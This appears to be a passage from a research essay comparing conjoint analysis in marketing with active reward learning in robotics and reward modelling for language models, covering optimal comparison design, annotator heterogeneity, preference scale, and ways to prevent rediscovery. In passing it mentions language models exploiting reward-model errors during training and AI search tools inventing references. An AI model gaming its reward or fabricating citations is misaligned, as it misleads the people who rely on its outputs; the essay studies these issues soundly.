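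Both results can be true. Hauser and Toubia hold one buyer's partworths fixed and average over the errors the buyer might make, while a Bayesian analyst holds the answers fixed and averages over the partworths that might have produced them. If the prior describes the population accurately, the Bayesian's estimates are right on average across buyers, even though they may be too high for a particular buyer. Liu, Otter and Allenby brought the dispute to practitioners in October 2007 with a talk called "Endogeneity Bias – Fact or Fiction?" at Sawtooth Software's conference.

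Robots that learn by volume removal or information gain already use all the answers and update their estimates by Bayes' rule. Liu and colleagues' argument applies to them as long as the choice model is accurate, so a roboticist who read about the 42% difference would have had little to fix. But the argument is only about how to interpret answers. If a robot asks about two identical trajectories, Bayes' rule correctly leaves its estimates unchanged, and the user has answered a question for nothing.

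### What a roboticist would have taken from it

Someone choosing a query rule in 2017 would most likely have started with the polyhedral method for choices, because it did nearly the same job. Copying the whole method would have prevented the hard-question problem. It takes its two options from opposite ends of the longest axis of uncertainty, and it requires every question to cut the region of possible partworths, which two identical options can't do. But the problem would have remained if they had copied only the principle of choice balance, because volume removal already had the same objective.

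Conjoint researchers also had less reason to discuss the danger, because product attributes usually come in a few distinct levels. A laptop bag either has a handle or doesn't, and no researcher would accidentally offer a choice between handles that differ by a millimetre. Trajectories vary continuously, so a computer searching for a high score can produce two that are almost identical.

Toubia and colleagues assumed a constant error rate in their 2007 paper, which would also have hidden the danger, because it makes a choice between options valued at 4.9 and 5.1 as good a question as a choice between 2 and 8. They did warn in a footnote that the most informative logit questions are nearly but not perfectly balanced, and referred readers to the 2005 appendix. A roboticist would have had to follow that footnote to find the dismissal of identical alternatives.

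Many marketers even saw difficulty as an advantage, and Hauser and Toubia list several of them. One believed that hard choices give better information, others that respondents find close comparisons more interesting, and others that people take longer over balanced options and so make fewer mistakes. Hauser and Toubia found no support for this in the laptop-bag ratings, where response error was 16% larger for the adaptive, balanced questions than for the fixed ones. Still, someone who surveyed this literature quickly could have concluded that hard questions were good for robots' users.

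In 1980, however, Steven Shugan had proposed that the mental effort of a choice is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in utility. A choice between options whose utilities differ by 0.2 would then take 100 times as much effort as one where they differ by 2, and a choice between identical options would take infinite effort. Under the 2019 stopping rule, a designer can subtract this kind of effort. Subtracting it from volume removal in 2017 would have ruled out questions that compare identical trajectories.

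Roboticists could also have found a remedy in machine learning, where researchers had been using expected information gain for years. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2016 robotics workshop paper, on comparisons that account for the user's uncertainty, as evidence that difficult questions frustrate people. If the 2017 method did not incorporate a solution from its own field, it probably would not have incorporated one from a marketing appendix.

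Conjoint research could have prevented the problem, but probably would not have. The best chance was a reviewer or colleague who knew the design literature. Someone familiar with minimal overlap might have immediately asked what volume removal does with two identical options.

Even then, conjoint research would have saved only about two years, from the presentation of volume removal in July 2017 to the 2019 conference paper that introduced its replacement. Bıyık and colleagues cite six papers from those years that used volume removal, most of them from 2019 and several from their own group. Participants in these studies may have answered harder questions than necessary, and the robots may have learned more slowly, but volume removal still beat the alternatives that Sadigh tested in 2017.

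## What did research on reward models for language models find again or miss?

Researchers who train reward models rediscovered efficient design about 30 years after marketers adopted it, and they have recently begun to model differences between annotators. They have paid less attention to a warning from conjoint analysis that researchers can't distinguish strong preferences from consistent answers using choices alone. The delay in adopting efficient design mostly meant that they paid for more comparisons than necessary. Differences between annotators and the confusion of strength with consistency matter more for alignment because they affect whose preferences a language model follows, and collecting more of the same data doesn't solve either problem.

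### Choosing comparisons by Fisher information

Marketers had D-efficient designs for choice surveys by 1994, and by 2004 they could adapt choice questions to each respondent. Researchers began applying optimal design to human feedback for AI systems around 2023.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, show how to do this with a neural network. Fisher information is easy to calculate for a weighted sum of known features. A neural network as a whole is not such a sum, but its earlier layers turn a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Shen and colleagues treat the numbers as fixed features while they choose the next comparisons. If d is the difference between two responses' features, and p is the predicted probability that an annotator picks the first, the comparison provides information p(1 − p) d dᵀ. The same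 formula applies to a choice between two laptop bags.

Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random. Each has ten stored responses, which makes 45 possible pairs per prompt and 22,500 in all. Keep 20,000 of these as candidates.
2. Use the current reward model to calculate d and p for each candidate.
3. Select a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant.
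4. Get labels for those pairs and retrain the whole network.

The third step needs a shortcut, since the number of ways to pick 500 pairs from 20,000 has more than 1,000 digits. Shen and colleagues start with every candidate included, calculate how much the determinant would fall if each pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. That effect is proportional to

p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d

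where M is the information matrix of all the candidates together. The approximate formula for the expected information gain from one query contains almost the same expression, with the current covariance matrix in place of M⁻¹. Because the shortcut scores each pair separately, it can still select two near-copies of the same comparison.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules. Several of them have close relatives in conjoint analysis.

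| Rule | Pairs it favours | Nearest relative in conjoint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Predicted answer closest to 50/50 | Utility balance |
| Maximum difference | Largest gap in predicted reward | None (marketers avoid such pairs) |
| Design matrix | Varied features, whatever the predicted answer | Designs that assume every partworth is zero |
| D-optimal | Varied features and an uncertain answer | D-efficient designs based on estimated partworths |
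| BatchBALD | Largest expected information gain for the batch | Entropy-reducing adaptive questions |

The entropy rule gives two identical responses the highest possible score, the same flaw that volume removal has in robotics. The D-optimal rule gives them a score of zero, because d is zero. Shen and colleagues note that a 2024 paper on active learning for language models used entropy together with the maximum-difference rule. Bıyık and colleagues had explained the flaw for robots five years earlier.

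Shen and colleagues ran their tests on Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless responses, using 40,000 training prompts and three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a new prompt, and how good the top-ranked response was. The D-optimal rule and a version that also counts information from earlier rounds outperformed the others and varied less between runs. Both did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Shen and colleagues present these gains as learning curves and don't give an overall percentage.

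They also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. All the rules became more efficient, and the entropy rule improved the most. One likely reason is that responses to a single prompt can be very similar, so many of the 50/50 pairs that the entropy rule selects provide little information. Responses to different prompts can have equal predicted rewards and still differ in many features.

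In these tests, existing reward models provided the labels instead of human annotators. This made the experiments affordable, but reward models don't tire or find close comparisons confusing the way people do. The results therefore show that the D-optimal rule recovers a known reward efficiently, but not how much effort it would save human annotators.

### Borrowed from statistics, without the marketing

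Shen and colleagues took their theory directly from statistics. They cite Chaloner and Verdinelli's review and a 2007 textbook on optimal design that Randall Tobias co-wrote. Tobias and two co-authors had recommended D-efficient designs to marketers in 1994, but Shen and colleagues cite no marketing research.

Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) review for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also cites no work on conjoint analysis. They describe reward modelling as logistic regression on differences between features, give the Fisher information of a comparison, and call data collection an adaptive experimental design problem. A conjoint researcher would recognise all of this. One of the three authors works at a business school, and their own method for choosing comparisons appeared in *Operations Research*, which had published Sauré and Vielma's ellipsoidal conjoint method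 seven years earlier. In this case, differences in venue and vocabulary do little to explain the missing citations.

Liu and colleagues group two 2024 papers with this work, *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* by Mukherjee and colleagues and *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* by Scheid and colleagues. Both choose a batch of comparisons that maximises a design criterion. According to Shen and colleagues, Mukherjee's group maximises the determinant of the feature matrix for answers that are not simply A or B. This is the design-matrix rule in the table, which ignores how predictable an answer is.

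In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose batches of trajectory comparisons by optimal design. They ignore how predictable each comparison is, leaving p(1 − p) out of the matrix that measures their uncertainty, so that they can update the matrix quickly. As a result, their error bounds include the square root of κ, the largest value that 1/(p(1 − p)) could take. κ is about 9.5 if the rewards of two trajectories never differ by more than 2, but nearly 3,000 if they can differ by 8. The paper cites a standard statistics textbook on optimal design, Luce, and a recent work on the economic theory of random choice.

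Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) make a similar simplification in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*. They want an image generator to learn one user's taste from choices among four images. The program writes a prompt for each image, one word or phrase at a time, so it can't directly assemble images with chosen features. They therefore optimise four ways of writing prompts, aiming for sets of images that together provide as much information as possible.

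The information depends on the user's choice probabilities, which nobody knows at the start. Schacht and colleagues set each of them to 1/4, as if the user found all four images equally attractive. Marketers made the same assumption until Huber and Zwerina showed how much a rough guess at the partworths helps. Schacht and colleagues have a reasonable justification, since less is known about a new user than about a market that a company has already surveyed. They also describe an adaptive version that would replace the 1/4 with estimates after the first batch of answers.

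In one of their experiments, a language model played the user and picked the image that best fitted a given style, such as "watercolor" or "medieval". The learned preferences predicted about 60% of its later choices, compared with 25% for guessing, even with the smallest training set. Random questions did worse when there was less data. But even the smallest set had 60 choices (ten rounds of six), while conjoint surveys usually ask each respondent for 10 to 20.

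Researchers who borrowed directly from statistics still got the central idea, because marketers had borrowed it from there too. They missed some of what marketers learned from using it, such as the value of starting with a rough guess at the weights. Even so, the delay was much shorter than 30 years, because researchers trained few reward models on human comparisons before 2017. Conjoint analysis also couldn't have supplied the whole method, since the idea of using a network's last layer as a set of features came from computer vision and Bayesian deep learning. If Huber and Zwerina's reductions of 10% to 50% had carried over, a project that bought 100,000 comparisons could have managed with 50,000 to 90,000. This is only an illustration, since their surveys had far fewer weights to estimate.

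### Two groups, one reward model

Conjoint researchers can ask each person so few questions because they use other people's answers to improve that person's estimate. They assume that each person's partworths are drawn from a population distribution, often a normal one. Economists call the resulting choice model a mixed logit. Hierarchical Bayes estimates the distribution and each person's partworths together.

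For a single partworth, with normal distributions throughout, the hierarchical estimate is

estimate = m + (t / (t + s)) × (own − m)

m is the population average, t is the variance between people, "own" is the estimate from one person's answers alone, and s is the error variance of that estimate. The combined estimate relies more on the population average when a person has answered fewer questions. Suppose m is 0, t is 4, and one person's answers alone give a partworth of 3. If those answers are fairly precise and s is 2, the combined estimate is 2. If the person has answered only a few questions and s is 12, the combined estimate is 0.75.

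Peter Lenk and colleagues, including Paul Green, applied hierarchical Bayes to conjoint analysis in 1996, and the method is now routine there. The standard reward model instead fits a single set of weights to all the annotators' comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming the annotators share the same preferences.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer detailed responses to brief ones by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer brief responses by the same amount. Under the logit model, the first group picks the detailed response 88% of the time and the second group 12% of the time. Together they pick it in 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 58%, of comparisons. A pooled reward model that fits this figure gives detailed responses an advantage of 0.31. A language model trained to maximize this reward would write detailed responses for everyone, although every annotator's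 preference is stronger than 0.31 and 40% of them prefer brief responses.

More comparisons would only measure the 0.31 more precisely. If each annotator answers just one question, researchers can't tell that there are two groups, because the same 58% would appear if every annotator slightly preferred detail. But if each annotator compares a detailed response with a brief one on two different topics, they would make the same kind of choice both times in 79% of cases if there are two groups, and in 51% if everyone has the same slight preference. Researchers can therefore detect the groups if they ask each annotator several questions and record who gave which answer.

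*PRISM*, a 2024 dataset, makes this possible. It contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models, along with information about each person's background. Liu and colleagues recommend it because it treats variation among users as something to study rather than as noise.

In one personalised reward model, by Lee, Sun and Liu (2026), the reward is vᵀΘφ, where φ lists the response's features, v lists the annotator's characteristics, and Θ is a table of coefficients that shows how the value of each feature depends on each characteristic. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features, which is the size of the feature list in some 7-billion-parameter models, Θ has almost 82,000 entries. Lee and colleagues assume that Θ has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns explain most of the variation. With three patterns, they have to estimate only about 12,000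 numbers.

Hierarchical conjoint models can use respondents' characteristics in much the same way, but they also let people with the same characteristics have different preferences. In the formula above, two annotators with the same v have the same preferences. If v contains only age and nationality, the model can't learn that one 30-year-old Canadian likes brief responses and another doesn't. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, comes closer to conjoint practice. It sorts preferences into several groups, each with its own reward model, as a marketer would with latent classes. It then trains the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

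Liu and colleagues connect this work to hierarchical modelling and to random-effects models of paired comparisons, which are statistical methods related to conjoint analysis. As with efficient design, they cite the statistics literature but not the marketing literature.

Here the delay could have harmed alignment, because a pooled reward model gives a minority worse responses however much data it is trained on. But it's hard to say how much of that harm conjoint research would have prevented. Many annotators judge responses by written guidelines rather than their own taste, so some of their disagreement is error, and pooling is the right way to reduce error. Conjoint research also doesn't establish what to do once the groups are known. A company that discovers two kinds of buyer can sell two bags, but a developer with one language model has to choose between averaging the groups' preferences,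 protecting the worst-off group and adapting to each user. Liu and colleagues list these as open questions about what a reward model should estimate.

### Strong preferences or consistent answers?

Suppose the 40% who prefer brief responses do so by 4 units instead of 2. They then pick the brief response 98% of the time. Across all annotators, the detailed response still wins 54% of comparisons, so the pooled reward model still scores it higher. But average utility is now 0.4 units higher for the brief response. The pooled model gets the average wrong because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Doubling the strength of the minority's preference raised their share of brief choices only from 88% to 98%.

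This assumes that 4 means a stronger preference, but the second group might care just as much as the first and answer more carefully. Choices alone can't separate the strength of a preference from the scale, which is higher when people answer more consistently. Asking the same question again doesn't help, because someone with a weak preference and someone who isn't paying attention will both give mixed answers.

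Conjoint researchers have studied this problem since the early 1990s. *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019) shows how much the scale can change with the way researchers ask. Respondents made 16 choices among smartwatches that differed in colour, shape, strap and price. Some saw mainly text descriptions. Others saw realistic images and knew that one in 500 of them would receive $500 in the form of a watch, cash or both, depending on their answers. Three weeks later, all respondents chose from a display of 12 watches or could buy none.

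The table shows the estimated scale relative to the choices in the text survey. The last column applies each scale to a pair of watches whose utilities differ by 2 in that survey.

| Survey | Choices | Relative scale | Chance of picking the preferred watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no incentive | Original survey | 1.00 | 88% |
| Images, with incentive | Original survey | 0.86 | 85% |
| Text, no incentive | Three weeks later | 0.35 | 67% |
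| Images, with incentive | Three weeks later | 0.61 | 77% |

The text survey got the most consistent answers but made the worst predictions. It predicted 24% of the later choices, compared with 39% for the survey with images and incentives and 8% for guessing. Anyone who took its high scale as a sign of accuracy would therefore have chosen the less accurate survey. Hauser and colleagues suggest that text questions are easier to answer consistently, which is little evidence of how people choose in a shop.

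Changing the scale equally for everyone leaves willingness to pay the same but alters forecasts. Hauser and colleagues calculated that the price at which two competing watchmakers would settle varied by $158 across the range of scales they considered. The scale could also determine whether the second company to enter the market should copy the first company's colour or choose a different one.

In a reward model, such a change leaves the ranking of responses the same. But developers usually train a language model with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Under this penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of writing one response instead of another by exp(difference in reward / τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If the original model writes two responses equally often and τ is 1, a reward difference of 2 raises the better response's share to 88%. If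 noisier annotators reduce the learned difference to 0.7, the share rises only to 67%. Developers can correct for this by lowering τ.

A single τ can't correct for a scale that varies between topics or annotators. If annotators find medical answers harder to judge than poems, their choices about medicine will be noisier, the learned differences in reward will be smaller, and training will change the model's medical answers less. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method of theirs that lets annotators' consistency vary with the type of question.

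Differences in scale also change how much influence each annotator has on a pooled reward model. Suppose half of the annotators prefer response A by 2 units and half prefer B by 2 units. The first half answer carefully, which doubles their scale, and the second half answer carelessly, which halves theirs. The first half pick A 98% of the time, while the second half pick B only 73% of the time, so A wins 63% of comparisons overall. Careful annotators probably should have more influence when the question is whether a proof is correct, but there's no obvious reason why they should when it is about tone.

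### When a different taste looks like an error

Reward-learning researchers already have a parameter for scale, as conjoint researchers do. In several models that Liu and colleagues review, all annotators share the same reward function, but each has a rationality coefficient, β, which multiplies the differences in reward in the logit formula. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of reliability or expertise, and the works they cite for it come from machine learning.

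Calling β "rationality" makes it easy to make the mistake that Hauser and colleagues warn about. An annotator who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. If enough annotators do this, the shared reward function will score longer responses higher, and the estimated β for those annotators will be high.

The shared reward also makes a difference in taste look like a lack of reliability. In the original example, where 60% of annotators prefer detail by 2 units and 40% prefer brevity by 2 units, suppose the shared reward matches the majority's preference. The minority's choices then fit best with a β of −1, as though they knew the right answer and deliberately chose the wrong one. If the researcher doesn't allow negative values, the best fit is zero, which treats their answers as coin flips and gives them no influence on the reward, whereas a pooled model without β would have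 counted them.

Active selection could make this worse. Under this model, the information from a comparison is β²p(1 − p) d dᵀ. For a close comparison, an annotator with a β of 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with a β of 0.5. Liu and colleagues review methods that choose both the annotator and the comparison, including their own, which uses D-optimality for both choices. Sending questions to the annotators who provide the most information saves money if β measures skill, but it means asking the minority less and less often if β partly measures agreement with the majority.

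Personalised rewards avoid this problem because they let the weights vary along with the scale, but they can't fully separate the two. If one person's weights are all half the size of another's, that person may care half as much or answer less consistently. Hauser and colleagues could measure changes in scale because they randomly assigned people to surveys and checked their answers against a later choice. The equivalent for a reward model would be to compare annotators' labels with what similar people choose when they use the system.

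The delay is hard to date because roboticists and AI researchers were using rationality coefficients by 2020 at the latest. They had the formula but lacked conjoint researchers' experience of misreading it. The arithmetic examples above show how a misreading could silence a minority, but not that this has happened in any deployed language model.

### What did laboratories lose?

The late arrival of work on efficient design harmed large laboratories only if they would have used it, and there is little sign that they would have. Nobody appears to have counted how often they select comparisons actively. In two well-known published cases, they didn't use measures of information to select them. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta made pairs more diverse by taking the two responses from different versions of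 the model and varying how randomly it wrote. Diverse pairs are likely to have larger feature differences, so Meta's approach gains part of the benefit of a D-optimal rule, but it doesn't account for which features still have uncertain weights in the reward model. Shen and colleagues describe how to prioritise comparisons as under-explored, apart from such rules of thumb.

Laboratories also had some reason to doubt that active selection was worth the effort. In a 2017 paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using comparisons between short video clips. They trained several reward networks, had each predict which clip a person would prefer, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random.

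Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and said that the expected value of information would be a better basis for choosing queries, so their result is evidence against one simple rule but doesn't show that random selection is generally as good. But Toubia and colleagues had also found in 2004 that random questions did almost as well as polyhedral ones once hierarchical Bayes was used to combine the answers of many respondents. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, most active rules were unstable, and the D-optimal ones stood out partly because they were stable. In 2017, a laboratory that had read all the conjoint research could reasonably have chosen to buy more comparisons selected at random.

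Selecting comparisons carefully may also save less money as labels become cheaper. Liu and colleagues describe two ways developers now avoid human comparisons. A language model can judge the responses at much lower cost, and a checker can often verify answers in mathematics and programming automatically. But a language model's judgments reflect its own preferences, so using one still leaves the question of whose preferences the reward model represents.

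On a fixed budget, inefficient comparisons can worsen a language model's behaviour as well as waste money. Shen and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses, and those trained on D-optimal comparisons chose better responses than others trained on the same number of labels. A less accurate reward model also has more errors for a language model to exploit during training. A laboratory can reduce this harm by buying more labels. But a pooled reward model that has learned to score detailed responses higher will keep doing so with more labels, and the 40% who wanted brief responses will still get detailed ones.

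## Which practices could prevent rediscovery?

No practice has a record of reliably preventing rediscovery. Researchers have tested two candidates, linking separate literatures through shared terms and searching with AI, and both miss a lot. The others are only proposals, though some are easy enough to try anyway.

| Practice | Cause it addresses | Who must act | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
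| Searching by problem and formula | Different vocabularies | Authors | Hours of reading | Proposed |
| Linking literatures through shared terms | Literatures that don't cite each other | Authors, librarians | Expert time spent on false leads | Tested, mainly in medicine |
| Common baselines | Methods that nobody compares | Maintainers of software libraries | Programming and user studies | Proposed |
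| Mixed teams, reviewers and workshops | Separate venues | Editors, conference organisers | Time spent finding people | Proposed |
| Shared teaching texts | Separate training | Teachers, textbook authors | Space in a full course | Proposed |
| AI literature search | Different vocabularies, too many papers | Authors, toolmakers | Checking irrelevant and false citations | Tested, mostly within computer science |

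The table has no row for differences in aim, because authors who use the answers for different purposes often have good reason not to cite each other.

### From a formula to a marketing paper

Suppose a roboticist in 2017 wants to "choose the comparison that halves the set of possible weights". Searching for those words would probably lead back to active learning, but the formula behind them leads further:

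1. Write down what an error-free answer means. If the user prefers trajectory A to B, then w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0, where w is the list of reward weights and Φ gives a trajectory's features.
2. Name the shape. Each answer keeps the weights on one side of a flat surface, and a region with flat sides is a polyhedron.
3. Take out the robot. The inequality contains only weights, features and options, so it applies wherever people choose between things with several attributes.
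4. Search for "polyhedral" together with "choice" or "preference". Toubia and colleagues' 2004 title, *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, contains the first two words.

The robotics method complicates the second step because it caps the length of the weight vector, which gives the region a curved side as well as flat ones. The roboticist would have to recognise that the cap only fixes the scale and that the answers make the flat cuts.

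Researchers can also find the other field's work by following references. *APRIL* (2012), an early paper on active preference learning for reinforcement learning, cites *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh. "Discrete choice" is the economists' term, and searching for it with "adaptive" added leads close to adaptive choice-based conjoint analysis. By 2020 this took far fewer steps, because *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* discusses Brochu's work and the polyhedral methods within the same page or two. It also mentions a 2013 method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that handles mistakes by limiting how many answers may contradict the estimate.

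All of these steps look easier in hindsight. Nobody appears to have tested whether researchers would take them without already knowing where they lead, and removing the robot from the description of the problem seems hard to automate. *RATIO* (2026) tests whether search programs can move from a problem to a more general formulation, among other tasks, using more than 3 million pairs of passages from computer science papers. Standard programs did not capture this move, and training them for it helped but left much room for improvement.

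### Swanson's fish oil

Don Swanson, an information scientist, showed in 1986 that two sets of papers can support a conclusion that appears in neither. His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* explains that he noticed patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together, and that an ingredient of fish oil reduces both. He concluded that fish oil might help these patients, a connection that citations would not have revealed.

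Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited a controlled trial in which researchers concluded that fish oil may improve patients' tolerance of cold. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes how they randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive-oil placebo. The trial was small, but it tested Swanson's idea independently of his reading of the literature.

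*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the general method. The searcher collects papers on two topics, such as fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, lists the terms that appear in both sets of titles, and asks an expert whether any of them suggests a real link between the topics. Swanson tried this with magnesium deficiency and migraine and found at least eleven such links, according to *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020).

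If A is active reward learning and C is conjoint analysis, the terms they share would point to duplicated work instead of a new hypothesis. A reader can check such a lead by comparing the equations, which takes much less work than running a clinical trial. But the closed version of the method requires the searcher to suspect C already, so the roboticist would need the open version, which starts from A and ranks unfamiliar literatures by how many terms they share with it.

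Comparing titles would be a poor way to connect these fields. The titles of the 2004 and 2017 papers share only the word "based", and Swanson's software, ARROWSMITH, discards thousands of uninformative words. Larger sets of papers would share more terms, such as "preference", but so would many unrelated literatures. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends comparing claims and evidence instead of relying only on words that occur together. For these two fields, that would mean matching papers by their rule for choosing a question.

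Later assessments of the method are mixed. Other researchers reproduced the fish-oil and migraine links with different software, but Bekhuis considers it a major problem that developers had no agreed test apart from Swanson's own discoveries and expert opinion. *Large-Scale Validation of Hypothesis Generation Systems via Candidate Ranking* (2018) makes a similar criticism. A system that reproduces the fish-oil link may have little success elsewhere. Bekhuis suggested testing the software on other confirmed discoveries, using only papers published before them.

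Few scientists adopted the tools. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four practitioners writing for the OECD, count roughly 25 published hypotheses from the main research groups. Experiments have confirmed some of them, but specialists in the method produced most of the analyses. These specialists, who study disconnected literatures, present their work mainly at meetings for biomedical informaticians, which the doctors and biologists who could use it don't attend.

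### Adding conjoint methods to a robotics library

A common baseline could connect two fields even if their members never read each other's papers, because everyone who uses the software would meet both methods. The obvious place for one is *APReL*, the software library for active reward learning. It offers five rules for choosing a query:

- volume removal;
- information gain;
- disagreement, which picks two likely but very different sets of weights and shows the best trajectory for each;
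- regret, the rule from Wilde and colleagues;
- Thompson sampling, which draws weights at random from the current distribution and acts as though they were correct.

None of the library's current rules is polyhedral or D-efficient, and the paper cites no conjoint research. But the library is designed to accept new rules, and outside contributions are welcome.

The D-efficient rule would be the easier addition. Let M be the information from the prior and the earlier questions. A new question with feature differences d multiplies the determinant of M by

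1 + p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d

where p is the probability that the user picks the first option. The library already holds a sample of plausible weights, so it could average this score over them. It would also have to pass the rule a list of earlier questions, which volume removal doesn't need.

Suppose earlier answers provide 4 units of information about speed and 1 about clearance. The robot can ask one of two perfectly balanced questions, each changing one feature by one unit. The speed question multiplies the determinant by 1 + 0.25/4, or about 1.06, and the clearance question multiplies it by 1.25. The D-efficient rule therefore selects the clearance question, while volume removal scores both questions at 0.50.

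The polyhedral rule would take more work to implement, but the disagreement rule already does part of it by picking two sets of weights and finding the best trajectory for each. A contributor could take the two sets from opposite ends of the direction in which the sampled weights vary most. The polyhedral method's budget would become a filter that keeps only trajectories whose reward under the average weights is below some limit. Without this filter, the same trajectory might be best for both sets of weights.

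This would be a hybrid, since the library's samples allow for response error and the 2004 method does not. A faithful copy would have to represent the robot's knowledge as a polyhedron. According to APReL's documentation, users can also replace the module that does this.

An informative experiment would compare polyhedral and D-efficient questions with questions chosen by information gain or at random, over the first 5 to 15 answers. D-efficiency and information gain should nearly agree after many answers, so any difference is most likely at the start, when a real user is still willing to help. Beating volume removal again would teach researchers little, because volume removal can give its highest score to a question that compares two identical trajectories.

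Every rule should use the same trajectories and estimation method, so only the questions differ. Some simulated users should make mistakes at a constant rate, since information gain and D-efficiency would otherwise benefit from assuming the same logit model that generates the answers. The researchers should measure regret as well as the error in the weights, then repeat the test with people, which would be the expensive part. A tie would also be worth publishing, because it would suggest that roboticists lost little by overlooking the conjoint methods.

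### Colleagues, reviewers and textbooks

A colleague from the other field can supply a missing reference without knowing the right search term. Toubia and colleagues, for example, got their ellipsoid approximation from an optimisation researcher at their university. But co-authorship helps the authors more than their readers. The 2008 paper by Abernethy and colleagues had marketing and machine-learning authors, yet neither Bıyık and colleagues nor Kaufmann and colleagues cite it.

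Smalheiser and colleagues propose workshops about a single practical problem and partnerships between scientists and search specialists, like those between scientists and statisticians. They also describe software that suggests collaborators from complementary fields, explains each suggestion, and could help find reviewers. A programme chair could use such a tool to assign each paper on preference questions one reviewer from outside robotics. These are proposals, and their effect on rediscovery has not been measured.

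Reviewers are an imperfect safeguard. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a scan by GPTZero, a maker of AI-text detection software, found 50 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference with invented references that reviewers had not flagged. A reviewer can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but must already know the work to notice that a reference is missing.

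People read textbooks and surveys before they have their own reading lists. The survey by Liu and colleagues briefly explains to statisticians that a prompt is a covariate (an explanatory variable), that a reward model is a hidden score inferred from comparisons, and that the penalty for moving away from the original model is a form of regularisation. It also comes with demonstration code that runs the whole process. A table of equivalent terms for conjoint analysis would be about as short as that explanation.

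But Liu and colleagues cite no conjoint research, so a text written to connect two fields can still leave out a third. An exercise might teach the connection between conjoint analysis and active reward learning better than a glossary. Students could derive the expected volume removed for a polyhedron and for a distribution of reward weights, then work out what each method does with two identical options.

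### What AI search finds and invents

Recent evaluations of AI literature search measure recall, the share of the relevant papers that a system finds. In *PaperAsk* (2025), GPT-5 found 33% of them, and only 14% of what it returned was relevant. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested whether research agents, which plan and run their own searches, could find the papers that experts had cited. The best agent found 21%. In a later test, newer agents raised recall mainly by listing more papers, and the best found 25%.

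Searching for prior work on an unsolved problem comes closer to the roboticist's position. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire*, removed the solutions from 476 computer science papers and gave agents only the problem and the literature up to three months before each paper appeared. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, found at least one relevant earlier paper for 72% of the problems, but on average it found only 21.5% of the relevant papers. The largest loss came at the first stage, where many useful papers never appeared in the search results.

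This test can't measure how well a system closes a citation gap, because Ding and colleagues count an earlier paper as relevant only if the later paper cited it. If they had included the 2017 volume-removal paper, an agent that found the polyhedral method would have earned no credit for it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, avoided part of this problem by asking 184 lead authors which earlier papers had helped or could have helped their projects. For questions about a particular subfield, the lead authors had not cited 44% of the papers they picked. They may have read some of these, but the figure suggests that useful work often goes uncited even within computer science.

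The best system in the main test, which ranks papers by the similarity of their text to the question, put 48% of the helpful papers in its top 20. Agents that used the same kind of ranking as a tool found 42%. An agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 found 51%, although its training data may have included the finished papers. Kim and colleagues found that helpful papers were no more similar to the question than related papers that the authors had rejected. Programs trained on scientific papers did much worse than general-purpose ones. Such training often uses citations as a sign that papers are related, so it helps little where citations are missing.

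Both tests cover only computer science, so neither shows how often AI search crosses into marketing. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) addresses transfer between fields, and counts a paper as a useful analogy only if there are at least two matching objects and a shared relation between them. Conjoint analysis would plausibly qualify because products match trajectories, partworths match reward weights, and a choice narrows the possible weights in both methods. But this test also starts from papers that researchers cited.

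Nobody can fairly rerun the roboticist's search with a current language model, because such models have trained on literature published after 2017, including papers that connect the two fields. A fair test would need a gap between fields that someone discovered after the model's training ended.

AI tools also invent references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were to works that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an audit of three language-technology conferences where the share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

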